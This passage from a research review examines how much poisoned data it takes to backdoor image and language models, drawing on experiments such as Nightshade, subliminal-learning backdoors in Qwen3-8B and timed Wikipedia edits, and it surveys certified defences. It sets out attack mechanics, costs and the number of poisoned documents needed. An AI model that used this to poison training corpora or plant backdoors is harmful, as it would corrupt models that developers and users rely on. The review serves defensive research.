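To check this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. They attribute part of the improvement to the attention layers, which learn a reusable way to identify a sequence and pass that information to the layers that store it.

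In the small model, this would mean that ηg/B grows during training. Clean data would then weaken a backdoor by spacing the poisoned samples further apart, but strengthen it by training the model to learn more from each one. That could help explain why models trained on more data did not need noticeably more poison. The comparison has limits, since a model can memorise a string of digits exactly, while a backdoor must also work in contexts that were not in its training data.

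Some evidence from language models supports the idea that a model memorises rare samples through the updates those samples themselves produce. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced how each part of Pythia's training changed the model's loss on particular texts. When a memorised text appeared in training, the resulting parameter updates were strongly aligned with what the model needed to reproduce it. However, much of the memorisation happened very early in pretraining, which fits less well with the idea that a model gets steadily better at memorising.

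The strongest evidence against a fixed number also comes from memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, up to 256 times each. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, which separates the effect of dilution from that of model size. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised the texts less strongly. When they inserted the texts only during certain phases of training, the models could forget those that did not appear again.

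Two differences may reconcile this with the backdoor results. Wei and colleagues inserted mostly ordinary English, which shares its words and patterns with the rest of the corpus, so further training keeps changing the weights that store it. Further training interferes far less with a rare trigger. Wei and colleagues also trained for longer relative to model size. Their 1-billion-parameter models saw between about 4 and 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, while Souly and colleagues never exceeded twice that amount in their runs from scratch. If real models behave at all like the one with weight decay, dilution should begin to show in those longer runs.

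## When does the surrounding clean data change the number needed?

Clean data dilutes an attack much more when the attack uses no rare trigger. Some attackers want a model to be wrong about an ordinary subject no matter who asks, and the training set may already contain thousands of correct samples on that subject.

### Competing with clean data on the same subject

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) attacks models that generate images from text, such as Stable Diffusion, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. The attacker inserts captioned images that make the model draw, say, a cat whenever someone asks for a dog. Correctly captioned images of dogs counteract the attack, but there are fewer of them than the size of the dataset suggests. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of nouns each appear with under 0.04% of the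 images.

The simplest version of the attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. One victim model was trained from scratch on a million images. On average, 2,260 of them related to the attacked subject, counting similar words such as "puppy". The attack succeeded 77% of the time with 500 mismatched pairs and 92% with 1,000. Those 500 pairs are 0.05% of the training set but 18% of the images on the subject.

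The full Nightshade method uses real photographs of dogs with matching captions. It alters each photograph slightly until the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a typical cat photograph, much as feature collision does. The poisoned images all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary captioned photographs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. About 100 poisoned images were enough for a high success rate.

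Shan and colleagues then added clean images on the subject. The number of poisoned images needed for 90% success grew in proportion, and averaged 2% of the related clean images. In the formula m* ∝ nᵇ, b is therefore 1 if n counts only the clean samples on the attacker's subject. Applying the 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic gives these estimates:

| Subject | Related clean images | Poisoned images needed | Share of the whole dataset |
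|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 | 0.0002% |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 | 0.0007% |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 | 0.002% |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 0.07% |

The estimates are rough because the 2% comes from a model trained on a million images. Even so, for the same share within the subject, the share of the whole dataset differs by a factor of more than 270 between "alien" and "portrait".

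Clean images of similar subjects also matter, because training on "puppy" affects what the model draws for "dog". With 100 poisoned images, the model drew the wrong thing 85% of the time for the chosen subject, 76% for its closest neighbours and 5% for distant subjects, which is about the error rate of a clean model. Clean pictures of puppies therefore help protect "dog" from poisoning.

Attacking 250 subjects at once, with 100 poisoned images each, also ruined pictures of subjects nobody had attacked. The 25,000 poisoned images, alongside 100,000 clean ones, made up 20% of the data, so general damage still required poisoning a large share of it.

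Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied classifiers in a similar way. Their attacker can only insert samples, and wants the model to make mistakes on one group of similar inputs while staying accurate on everything else. The basic method is to add mislabeled samples that resemble the group. On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images, well under 1% of the data, produced a 74% error rate on one group. On a set of face photographs, 29 added images raised the error on one group by 50%.

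Jagielski and colleagues also proved that models that decide locally are inherently vulnerable to this. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels a photograph by a vote among the most similar training samples. If 100 clean samples resemble the attacker's group, a little over 100 mislabelled ones can win the vote, whether the rest of the training set has ten thousand samples or ten million. Other factors besides the group's size also matter. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups in the same dataset were much more vulnerable than others, even under attacks stronger than label flipping.

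The same reasoning applies to facts in text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made models trained on the data more likely to repeat medical errors.

Poisoning 0.001% of a corpus can affect a very different share of the text on each medical subject. The study's supplement counts how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. A million false tokens would be about 1% of the text on a common condition that has 100 million clean tokens, but half of the text on an unusual drug that has only a million.

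### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data on a related subject can also help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned samples that have little or no effect on their own but plant a backdoor once the developer adds clean samples. The name refers to homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to it. This works when both are copies of the same original model. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists, so the poisoned data contained no German. For the clean data, the same model continued lists without the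 German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

They fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures and asked them everyday questions, such as a request for a short story. These are the results when the user was called Michael:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Answers in German |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |
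| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4.0% |

In the mixture with 100,000 clean lists, users with other names always got answers in English. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest at a poison share of 30% and disappeared at 0% and 100%. In a second set of runs, the peak was lower and came at 35%, so its exact position is uncertain.

Adding clean data also lengthens training, but the extra steps don't explain the result. A model that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took still never answered in German. The trigger was also necessary. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the samples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

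At least some of the clean samples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing every clean list with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers.

In one of the experiments that didn't involve subliminal learning, the poisoned samples had Michael ask for the name of a bird and the model answer with an obsolete name from a book published in 1838. Training on such answers can make a model talk like someone from the 19th century. With 600 poisoned samples alone, at most 10% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael sounded like this, but adding 20,000 clean samples that used current bird names raised the share to 71.9%. Another language model judged the answers leniently. A hand check of 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century in related runs found a coherent 19th-century persona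 in only 55.5%.

The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Here the poisoned samples showed a model gaming a task's criteria under a prompt that asked it to do so. Developers sometimes train with such prompts so that the model won't misbehave without them. After training on the poisoned samples alone, 6.7% of the answers under the prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the samples were clean, the figure was 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the rise.

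In an experiment with handwritten digits by Clarke and colleagues, the effect of adding clean data depended on which digits were added. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also had correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then tested whether putting the patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the model classify it as a 7. This happened 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 more clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

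On the digits 0 to 4, however, the patch nearly always worked, with or without the extra clean data. The model had already learned the backdoor for the kind of picture in the poison, and the clean data extended it to other kinds. The German experiment also tested the trigger in a new setting, since the model trained on number lists and then answered everyday questions. Extra clean data gave no such boost to the gibberish and language-switching backdoors, perhaps because their tests closely resembled the poisoned samples.

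### Why the contrast helps

If every number list in the training data comes from Michael, the hidden German influence could be linked to either Michael or number lists. Training tends to link it to the lists, because they are more prominent and this link takes a smaller change to the weights. An everyday question from Michael then doesn't trigger the influence, because it contains no number list. Adding clean lists from other users weakens the link to lists, so training links the influence to Michael instead.

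Clarke and colleagues express this with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. With m poisoned and n clean samples, the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn)).

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The penalty acts like extra samples without the trait, of which *a* contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger. Because the trigger is the less prominent feature, *c* is much larger than *a*.

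For illustration, they set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 clean samples of the same task raises it to 76%, while any number of unrelated samples leaves it at 3%. Solving the formula for m gives the number of poisoned samples needed for L to reach 50% when q is 1:

| Clean samples of the same task | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|
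| 1,000 | No number is enough |
| 2,000 | 5,591 |
| 3,000 | 2,952 |
| 10,000 | 1,763 |
| 100,000 | 1,523 |
| 1 million | 1,502 |

Clean data at first makes the attack cheaper and then stops mattering, which leaves a nearly fixed poison count.

The formula matches the general pattern but not the details. With q at 1, it predicts that the peak for a fixed total falls at a share of about 50%, but the observed peak was at 30% to 35%. Matching that would take a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, even though the clean and poisoned requests were almost identical. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, learned the backdoor perfectly from 200,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

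The number of poisoned lists predicted the attack's success better than their share of the training set, although more clean data weakened the attack when that number was near the minimum needed. Alongside 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B, 500 led to German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 did so 70% of the time. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German answers in two runs fell from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2% as the clean lists increased from 25,000 to 200,000. With 1,500, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. Those 1,500 lists were only 0.4% of the training set, compared with 2% for 500 poisoned lists among 25,000 clean ones.

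The minimum also seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, the model never learned the backdoor with batches of 16, 32 or 64, and sometimes did with larger ones. This is the opposite of what the simple model with one weight for the trigger predicts, because smaller batches give each poisoned sample more influence in that model. The optimiser may be part of the reason, since Gemma never learned the German backdoor under plain gradient descent.

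These clean lists and the clean dog pictures in Nightshade both share a subject with the poison, but they have opposite effects. A clean dog picture is paired with the word that triggers the attack and contradicts what the attacker wants the model to learn about that word, whereas a clean number list never mentions Michael. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, but an attacker there would probably already have plenty of contrast, because a web corpus contains huge amounts of ordinary text without the trigger.

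### Competing for room in the model

Even clean data on unrelated subjects can hinder an attacker if the model has too little capacity to learn everything. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and measured how much of the biographies language models memorised. One dataset gave five facts, such as birthplace and employer, about each of 320,000 people.

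Gu and colleagues found that a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of its training data or less, but began to learn them above 30%. Training for longer barely helped at low shares. When biographies were 20% of the data, the model's accuracy stayed near zero even after 512 billion tokens, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models, of up to 6.9 billion parameters, showed similar jumps in memorisation.

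This seems to contradict the finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor. Gu and colleagues explain their result by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. It can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the average loss most for the space it takes up. The value of a fact is proportional to f, the fraction of the training data in which it appears. Web text always offers something else to learn, but a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns, so it gains less from each additional one. A model of size M therefore learns a fact only if f exceeds a threshold

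f* ∝ 1/M^(α+1),

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of about 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

This threshold is compatible with a fixed count of poisoned documents if models and datasets grow together. A developer who makes a model ten times as large and follows the Chinchilla ratio also uses ten times as much data. With the same number of poisoned documents, the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10, but the threshold falls by a factor of 14, so the fraction exceeds the threshold by a slightly larger factor than before.

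The actual frequencies are also consistent. At a 20% share, each biography made up about 0.00006% of the training data. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's training tokens, more than twice as much, and they all taught the same rule. That model also had almost 190 times as many parameters as the one that failed to learn the biographies.

The theory predicts that a fixed number of poisoned examples will eventually become too small if the developer adds clean data without enlarging the model, because the frequency of the poison falls while the threshold stays the same. This fits the *Hubble* experiments, where a larger corpus weakened memorisation. But the theory describes a model trained until it makes the best possible use of its capacity, which a single pass through the data may not achieve.

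It also suggests that an attacker does better to concentrate the poison on fewer claims. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none. When they threw away a random half and repeated the rest more often, accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5% instead of half, each biography appeared too rarely, and accuracy was almost zero. By the same logic, an attacker who spread 1,000 documents over 100 false claims might fail with all of them, even if 1,000 documents about one claim would have worked.

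### When the model sees the poison

Most experiments that support a fixed count scattered the poison at random through the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to answer harmful requests after a trigger, they also tried putting all the poison at the beginning or the end.

When the poisoned samples came at the beginning, the model learned the backdoor, but the harmless samples that followed weakened it. After 100,000 harmless samples, the success rate was close to zero regardless of the number of poisoned samples.

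Unrelated clean data can raise the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs, at least when all of it comes before the poison. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned samples were enough to plant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning, but about 100 were needed at the end. The harmless fine-tuning in between must have made the model harder to poison, and when there was less of it, the attacker needed fewer samples at the end. They have no good explanation for this. Their Pythia experiments found no such effect from earlier pretraining, but those experiments used far more poison.

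Backdoors from pretraining faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of poison, then on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in its schedule. Each doubling of the number of clean steps lowered the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In other runs, the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to find a rule.

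Immediately after the poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. Further training on clean text soon stopped this, which would also help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

The timing of an attack also affects how much clean data the poison competes with. Shan and colleagues attacked existing image models during an update with 100,000 new images. The models had already seen an average of 986,000 images related to each subject. Two percent of that would be almost 20,000, but 750 of the simple mismatched pairs succeeded 85% of the time. If the subjects were as common in the update as in the original data, the update contained only about 160 clean images related to each one, so the poison outnumbered them.

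The same scarcity helps the poison survive further training on clean data. Shan and colleagues poisoned one of these models with 500 images, then trained it on another 200,000 clean images chosen at random. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. By the same estimate, only about 330 of the 200,000 would have been on the poisoned subject.

Clean data that directly opposes the attacker's behaviour weakens a backdoor much faster than ordinary clean data does. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after a trigger, one poisoned with 90 samples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. They fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective samples sharply weakened the backdoor, and with 100 the attack's success rate was below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective samples brought the success rate almost to zero,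 whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

None of the corrective samples needed to contain the trigger, so a developer can use this method without knowing the trigger. But they have to guess which behaviour the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small number of weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor unusually easy to remove.

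## How much poisoning can a defence guarantee against?

A certified defence gives a prediction together with a certificate, a proof that no attacker within a stated budget could have changed that prediction, whatever poison they used. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess which behaviour the attacker planted. A certificate covers a single input, whereas the bound that Steinhardt and colleagues proved for filtered data limits the average error. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the percentage of test inputs on which the model is both correct and certified at a given budget.

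### Training many models and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certificates against attackers who can insert or delete any samples they like. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a hash for each sample, a number that depends only on the sample itself (they used the sum of an image's pixel values), and use it to assign the sample to one of k parts.
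2. Train a separate model on each part, fixing the order of the samples and the random seed so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Have all k models classify the input, and return the answer with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting a sample changes only one part, and so at most one vote. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned sample lets the attacker choose the vote of the model trained on that part.

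Suppose there are 50,000 training samples and k is 250, so each model learns from about 200. For some photograph, 150 models vote "dog", 60 vote "cat" and 40 vote for other classes. An insertion or deletion can at most turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which narrows the gap of 90 by two. The prediction therefore survives 45 insertions or deletions, ignoring ties. Modifying a sample can affect two votes, because it removes the original from one part and may put the new version in another, so the prediction survives only 22 modifications. If the hash ignores labels, a label flip affects only one vote because the image stays in the same part, so the prediction survives 45 flips.

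The guarantee can never exceed k/2, so using more parts allows a larger guarantee, but each model then trains on less data and is less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the vote was right 70.2% of the time with 50 parts and 44.5% with 1,000, while ordinary networks exceed 90%.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the method also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

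### How much weaker is a label-only attacker?

Levine and Feizi built another version for attackers who can change only labels. Since the images are trustworthy, every model can learn visual features from all of them, and needs its own part only for the labels. The table shows the largest budget at which at least half of the test images were still correct and certified, using the best number of parts for each attacker:

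| Dataset | Training images | Insertions or deletions | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9 | 392 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 39,209 | 20 | 176 |

Nine insertions or deletions amount to four arbitrary modifications, so on CIFAR-10 the guarantee covers about 100 times as many label flips as modifications. The ratio is about 18 for the traffic signs and 2.5 for the digits.

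These ratios mostly reflect how much the defender gains from being able to trust the images. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has about 50 labelled images. Models trained on those alone were right 23.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they could use features from the whole dataset. Digits are easier to learn, so the extra images helped less. The certificates give only lower limits on what an attacker needs, so they don't imply that ten poisoned images would defeat the vote. Gradient matching used between 50 and 500 against undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

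The strongest guarantee was for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. The defence classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified all of those predictions against 5,952 label flips, or 46% of the 13,007 training labels. No defence could tolerate many more flips, because flipping half the labels in each class would leave no information in them.

### Certificates that look inside the models

Counting votes underestimates how much poisoning an ensemble can withstand if a model can tolerate more than one wrong label. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, then finds the fewest label flips that would change the ensemble's result.

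The models are heavily regularised, and each training label adds a fixed amount to the score of a test image, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the most influential labels first. If the score is 30 and the most influential labels each contribute 1, every flip lowers the score by 2, and the prediction changes at the 16th flip.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 flips using 10 parts, compared with 173 using 1,000 parts. Levine and Feizi's median of 392, for a different type of model, is higher. But a single model trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, 2% of the training set, while a vote among 1,000 models can't certify more than 500. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and approximate for real ones. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers exact certificates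 for standard training without assuming infinite width.

### Limiting how far each sample can change

Partition voting's guarantee does not improve when the attacker is limited in what they can do to each sample. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) assumes limits on both the number of modified samples and the number of features changed in each. Its defence trains 1,000 models, each on a small random selection of the data with some features randomly changed. A small selection probably contains little poison, and the random changes help to hide an alteration to one or two pixels.

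When the attacker could modify about 0.5% of the MNIST training images, certified accuracy was 73.9% if they could change one pixel per image and 39.2% if they could change any number of pixels. At 1% of the images, these figures fell to 46.2% and zero. Limiting the attacker to eight pixels per image gave almost the same certificates as setting no limit.

The random changes also weaken the guarantee against an attacker with no pixel limit. Without them, the same method had a certified accuracy of 61.5% against this attacker at the 0.5% budget. A developer who wrongly assumes that alterations will be small therefore loses protection. Guarantees were weaker still against backdoors, where the attacker also alters the test input, and the certified budgets were almost zero on CIFAR-10 and a large malware dataset.

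*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) extends this approach to four separate limits: the number of modified samples, the change to each sample's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. It certifies a range of combinations, such as many slightly altered samples or a few heavily altered ones, rather than a single number. It assumes the attacker can only modify samples, so the certificates do not cover someone who adds new web pages to a corpus.

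### Guarantees for language models

Chatbots are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it and an answer can be reworded in many harmless ways. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between preventing any change in the output and preventing a particular harmful output.

Suppose 500 models vote on the next token, with 300 votes for one token, 200 for another and none for a harmful one. An attacker needs to change about 50 votes to change which token wins. To make the harmful token win, the attacker must move about 167 votes to it from the two leading tokens.

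In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to choose software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100. For the median request, an attacker would need to insert or delete at least 249 examples (0.5% of the dataset) to make the system call a different valid tool. The system picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

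Guarantees for preference data were much weaker. With 20 parts and standard voting, the defence could guarantee the exact wording of only about the first six tokens of a response against a single insertion or deletion. The defence did better against a real attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data, far beyond any certified budget. In one case, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

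All the models in these votes start from the same pretrained model, so the guarantees don't cover poison in the pretraining data, which could affect every vote.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the most efficient learner needs s clean samples to get a prediction right, then a defence with N training samples can tolerate at most on the order of

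N/s

poisoned ones. The attacker here knows what clean data look like and can both insert and delete samples.

For a task that takes s = 1,000 clean samples to learn, the limit is on the order of 1/s, or 0.1% of the training set. That is 50 poisoned samples in a set of 50,000, or 5,000 in a set of 5 million. At that share, a random selection of 1,000 samples contains one poisoned sample on average, and only about 37% of such selections contain none.

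Partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. With s samples in each part, there are N/s parts, and a prediction survives gN/(2s) insertions or deletions when the gap between the top two answers is a fraction g of the votes. In the dogs and cats example, that is 0.36 × 50,000/(2 × 200) = 45. This follows from Levine and Feizi's proof, as long as models trained on s samples agree well enough. The conjecture is that no other defence can do much better.

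Wang and colleagues proved matching limits for two simple tasks. In the first, the learner can already sort images perfectly into k groups and only has to learn which name belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k clean samples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by changing on the order of N/k samples. In the second, there are M possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can't infer an input's label without having seen that input. The numbers of clean and changed samples are then on the order of M and N/M, respectively.

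They also analysed classes whose data follow bell curves, and gave a more general argument. Suppose the right answer depends on which of two distributions produced the data, and let δ be the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ samples, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing, on average, δN of the N training samples.

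This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because telling the distributions apart can take far more than 1/δ samples. For example, suppose every sample shows the same ambiguous picture, and 51% of annotators call it a dog. It takes about 10,000 labels to be fairly confident that "dog" is the majority answer. With a million labels, N/s is about 100, but an attacker would have to flip 10,000 labels to bring the majority down to 50%. This discrepancy grows without limit as the majority gets narrower, so the N/s rule can't hold for every task with noisy labels. The number of poisoned samples the defence tolerates is still proportional to N.

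Measuring the budget as a share of the training set has firmer support. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who knows which input they want the model to get wrong and can replace a share η of the training set. They proved that if one of the learner's possible rules fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules are. For noisy data, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives a lower limit of order √(dη) on the additional error. Ignoring constants, these limits are 0.1% and about 3% when d = 10 and η = 0.01%. For a fixed number of poisoned samples, both fall towards zero as the dataset grows.

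### Better learners make better defences

If N/s is the right guide, developers can strengthen a defence by finding models that learn from fewer samples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the voting models on more varied distortions of the images, a standard way to learn more from limited data. On CIFAR-10, the models needed about half as many images for the same accuracy, so the defence could split the training data into twice as many parts, and the certified budget roughly doubled. On the traffic signs, the budget more than tripled.

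Pretraining can help even more. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) used models pretrained to connect images with text. With five classes and ten examples of each, it achieved 96% certified accuracy when three samples were poisoned.

Wang and Feizi also found that N/s is a useful estimate of how many parts a developer can use without losing much accuracy. They tested voting on 1.28 million ImageNet images, using smaller models as the number of parts grew. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but the small models took at least five times as long to classify the test images.

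### Is this compatible with a fixed poison count?

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models, however much clean data there was. This is compatible with N/s growing with the dataset, because N/s describes the best possible defence, and the ordinary training they studied can fall far short of it.

Suppose a developer splits a million documents into 1,000 parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among the models. An attacker who inserts 250 documents can reach at most 250 of them. If all the models trained without poisoned documents give the same answer to a prompt containing the trigger, that answer gets at least 750 votes. With ten million documents in 10,000 parts, the same 250 documents reach at most 2.5% of the models. A single model trained on all the documents learns the backdoor, but here the clean models don't respond to the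 trigger and outvote the others.

However, N/s grows in proportion to the dataset only if s stays the same. Suppose one document in 100,000 mentions a certain drug, so a learner needs on the order of 100,000 documents to find out anything about it. In a corpus of 10 million, N/s is 100, which is also the number of documents about the drug. If the developer adds 90 million documents that never mention it, s grows tenfold along with N, and the limit stays at 100. Similarly, in the *Nightshade* experiments on image generators, the poison needed grew with the number of clean images on the same subject.

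The same problem affects abilities that a language model acquires only from an enormous corpus. If an ability takes nearly the whole corpus to learn, s is close to N, and N/s is close to 1. Splitting the corpus into 1,000 parts and training a model on each would produce 1,000 models without that ability. Ghitu and Wicker could train useful models on 100 examples each because pretraining had already taught the models most of what they needed.

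## What does the choice of measure change about the risk to large models?

A commercial chatbot normally relies on one model trained on the whole corpus, with no vote among clean models to protect it. How exposed that model looks depends on whether a poisoner needs a share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, the two kinds of budget compare as follows:

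| Training corpus | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

If attackers must control 0.1% of the training data, they need 1,250 times as many poisoned documents for the largest corpus as for the smallest. If 250 documents are always enough, they need the same number for both, and the larger corpus includes more web pages where they could place them. Souly and colleagues therefore conclude that attacks become easier as models grow.

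However, the gap between 8.9 million and 250 exaggerates the effect of the measure. Earlier researchers chose 0.1% as a share an attacker might plausibly poison, not as the minimum that works. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's data, and the same share of 15 trillion tokens is about 14,400 documents. Switching from a share to a count therefore lowers the requirement by a factor of 58. The remaining factor of about 620 arises because 0.1% is far more than a simple backdoor needs.

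### What an attacker can buy or edit

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, put prices on poisoning image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. An attacker who bought lapsed domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. The next table shows the minimum that $1,000 would have bought in five datasets, with the image counts worked out from the percentages:

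| Dataset | Size | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

FaceScrub is about 60 times as exposed as LAION-2B-en when judged by share, but LAION-2B-en is about 380 times as exposed when judged by count. The difference in share is partly due to age, since more of an older dataset's domains have lapsed.

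To see what such an attacker could do, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, leaving the captions alone. That was 0.00025% of the dataset, and $1,000 would have bought 200 times as much. The attack made a model misclassify a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter reject a chosen image more than 90% of the time. The experiments used only one dataset size, so they don't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset mattered.

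For text, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia. Developers usually train on its official snapshots. Wikipedia copies articles into these snapshots in such a regular order that an attacker can predict, typically to within half an hour, when it will copy a given article. A malicious edit made shortly beforehand can enter the snapshot even if editors soon remove it from the live site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, ignoring limits on editing speed and bans for abuse.

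An attacker who can poison 6.5% of Wikipedia controls a different share of the training data in different corpora. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so the attacker could reach about 0.27% of the total. In Dolma 3, a newer corpus, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The comparison is rough because the OLMo figure counts tokens and the Dolma 3 figure counts documents. An attacker who needed a 0.1% share could use Wikipedia against the older corpus but not the newer one. For an attacker who needs 250 documents, the difference hardly matters, because 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles.

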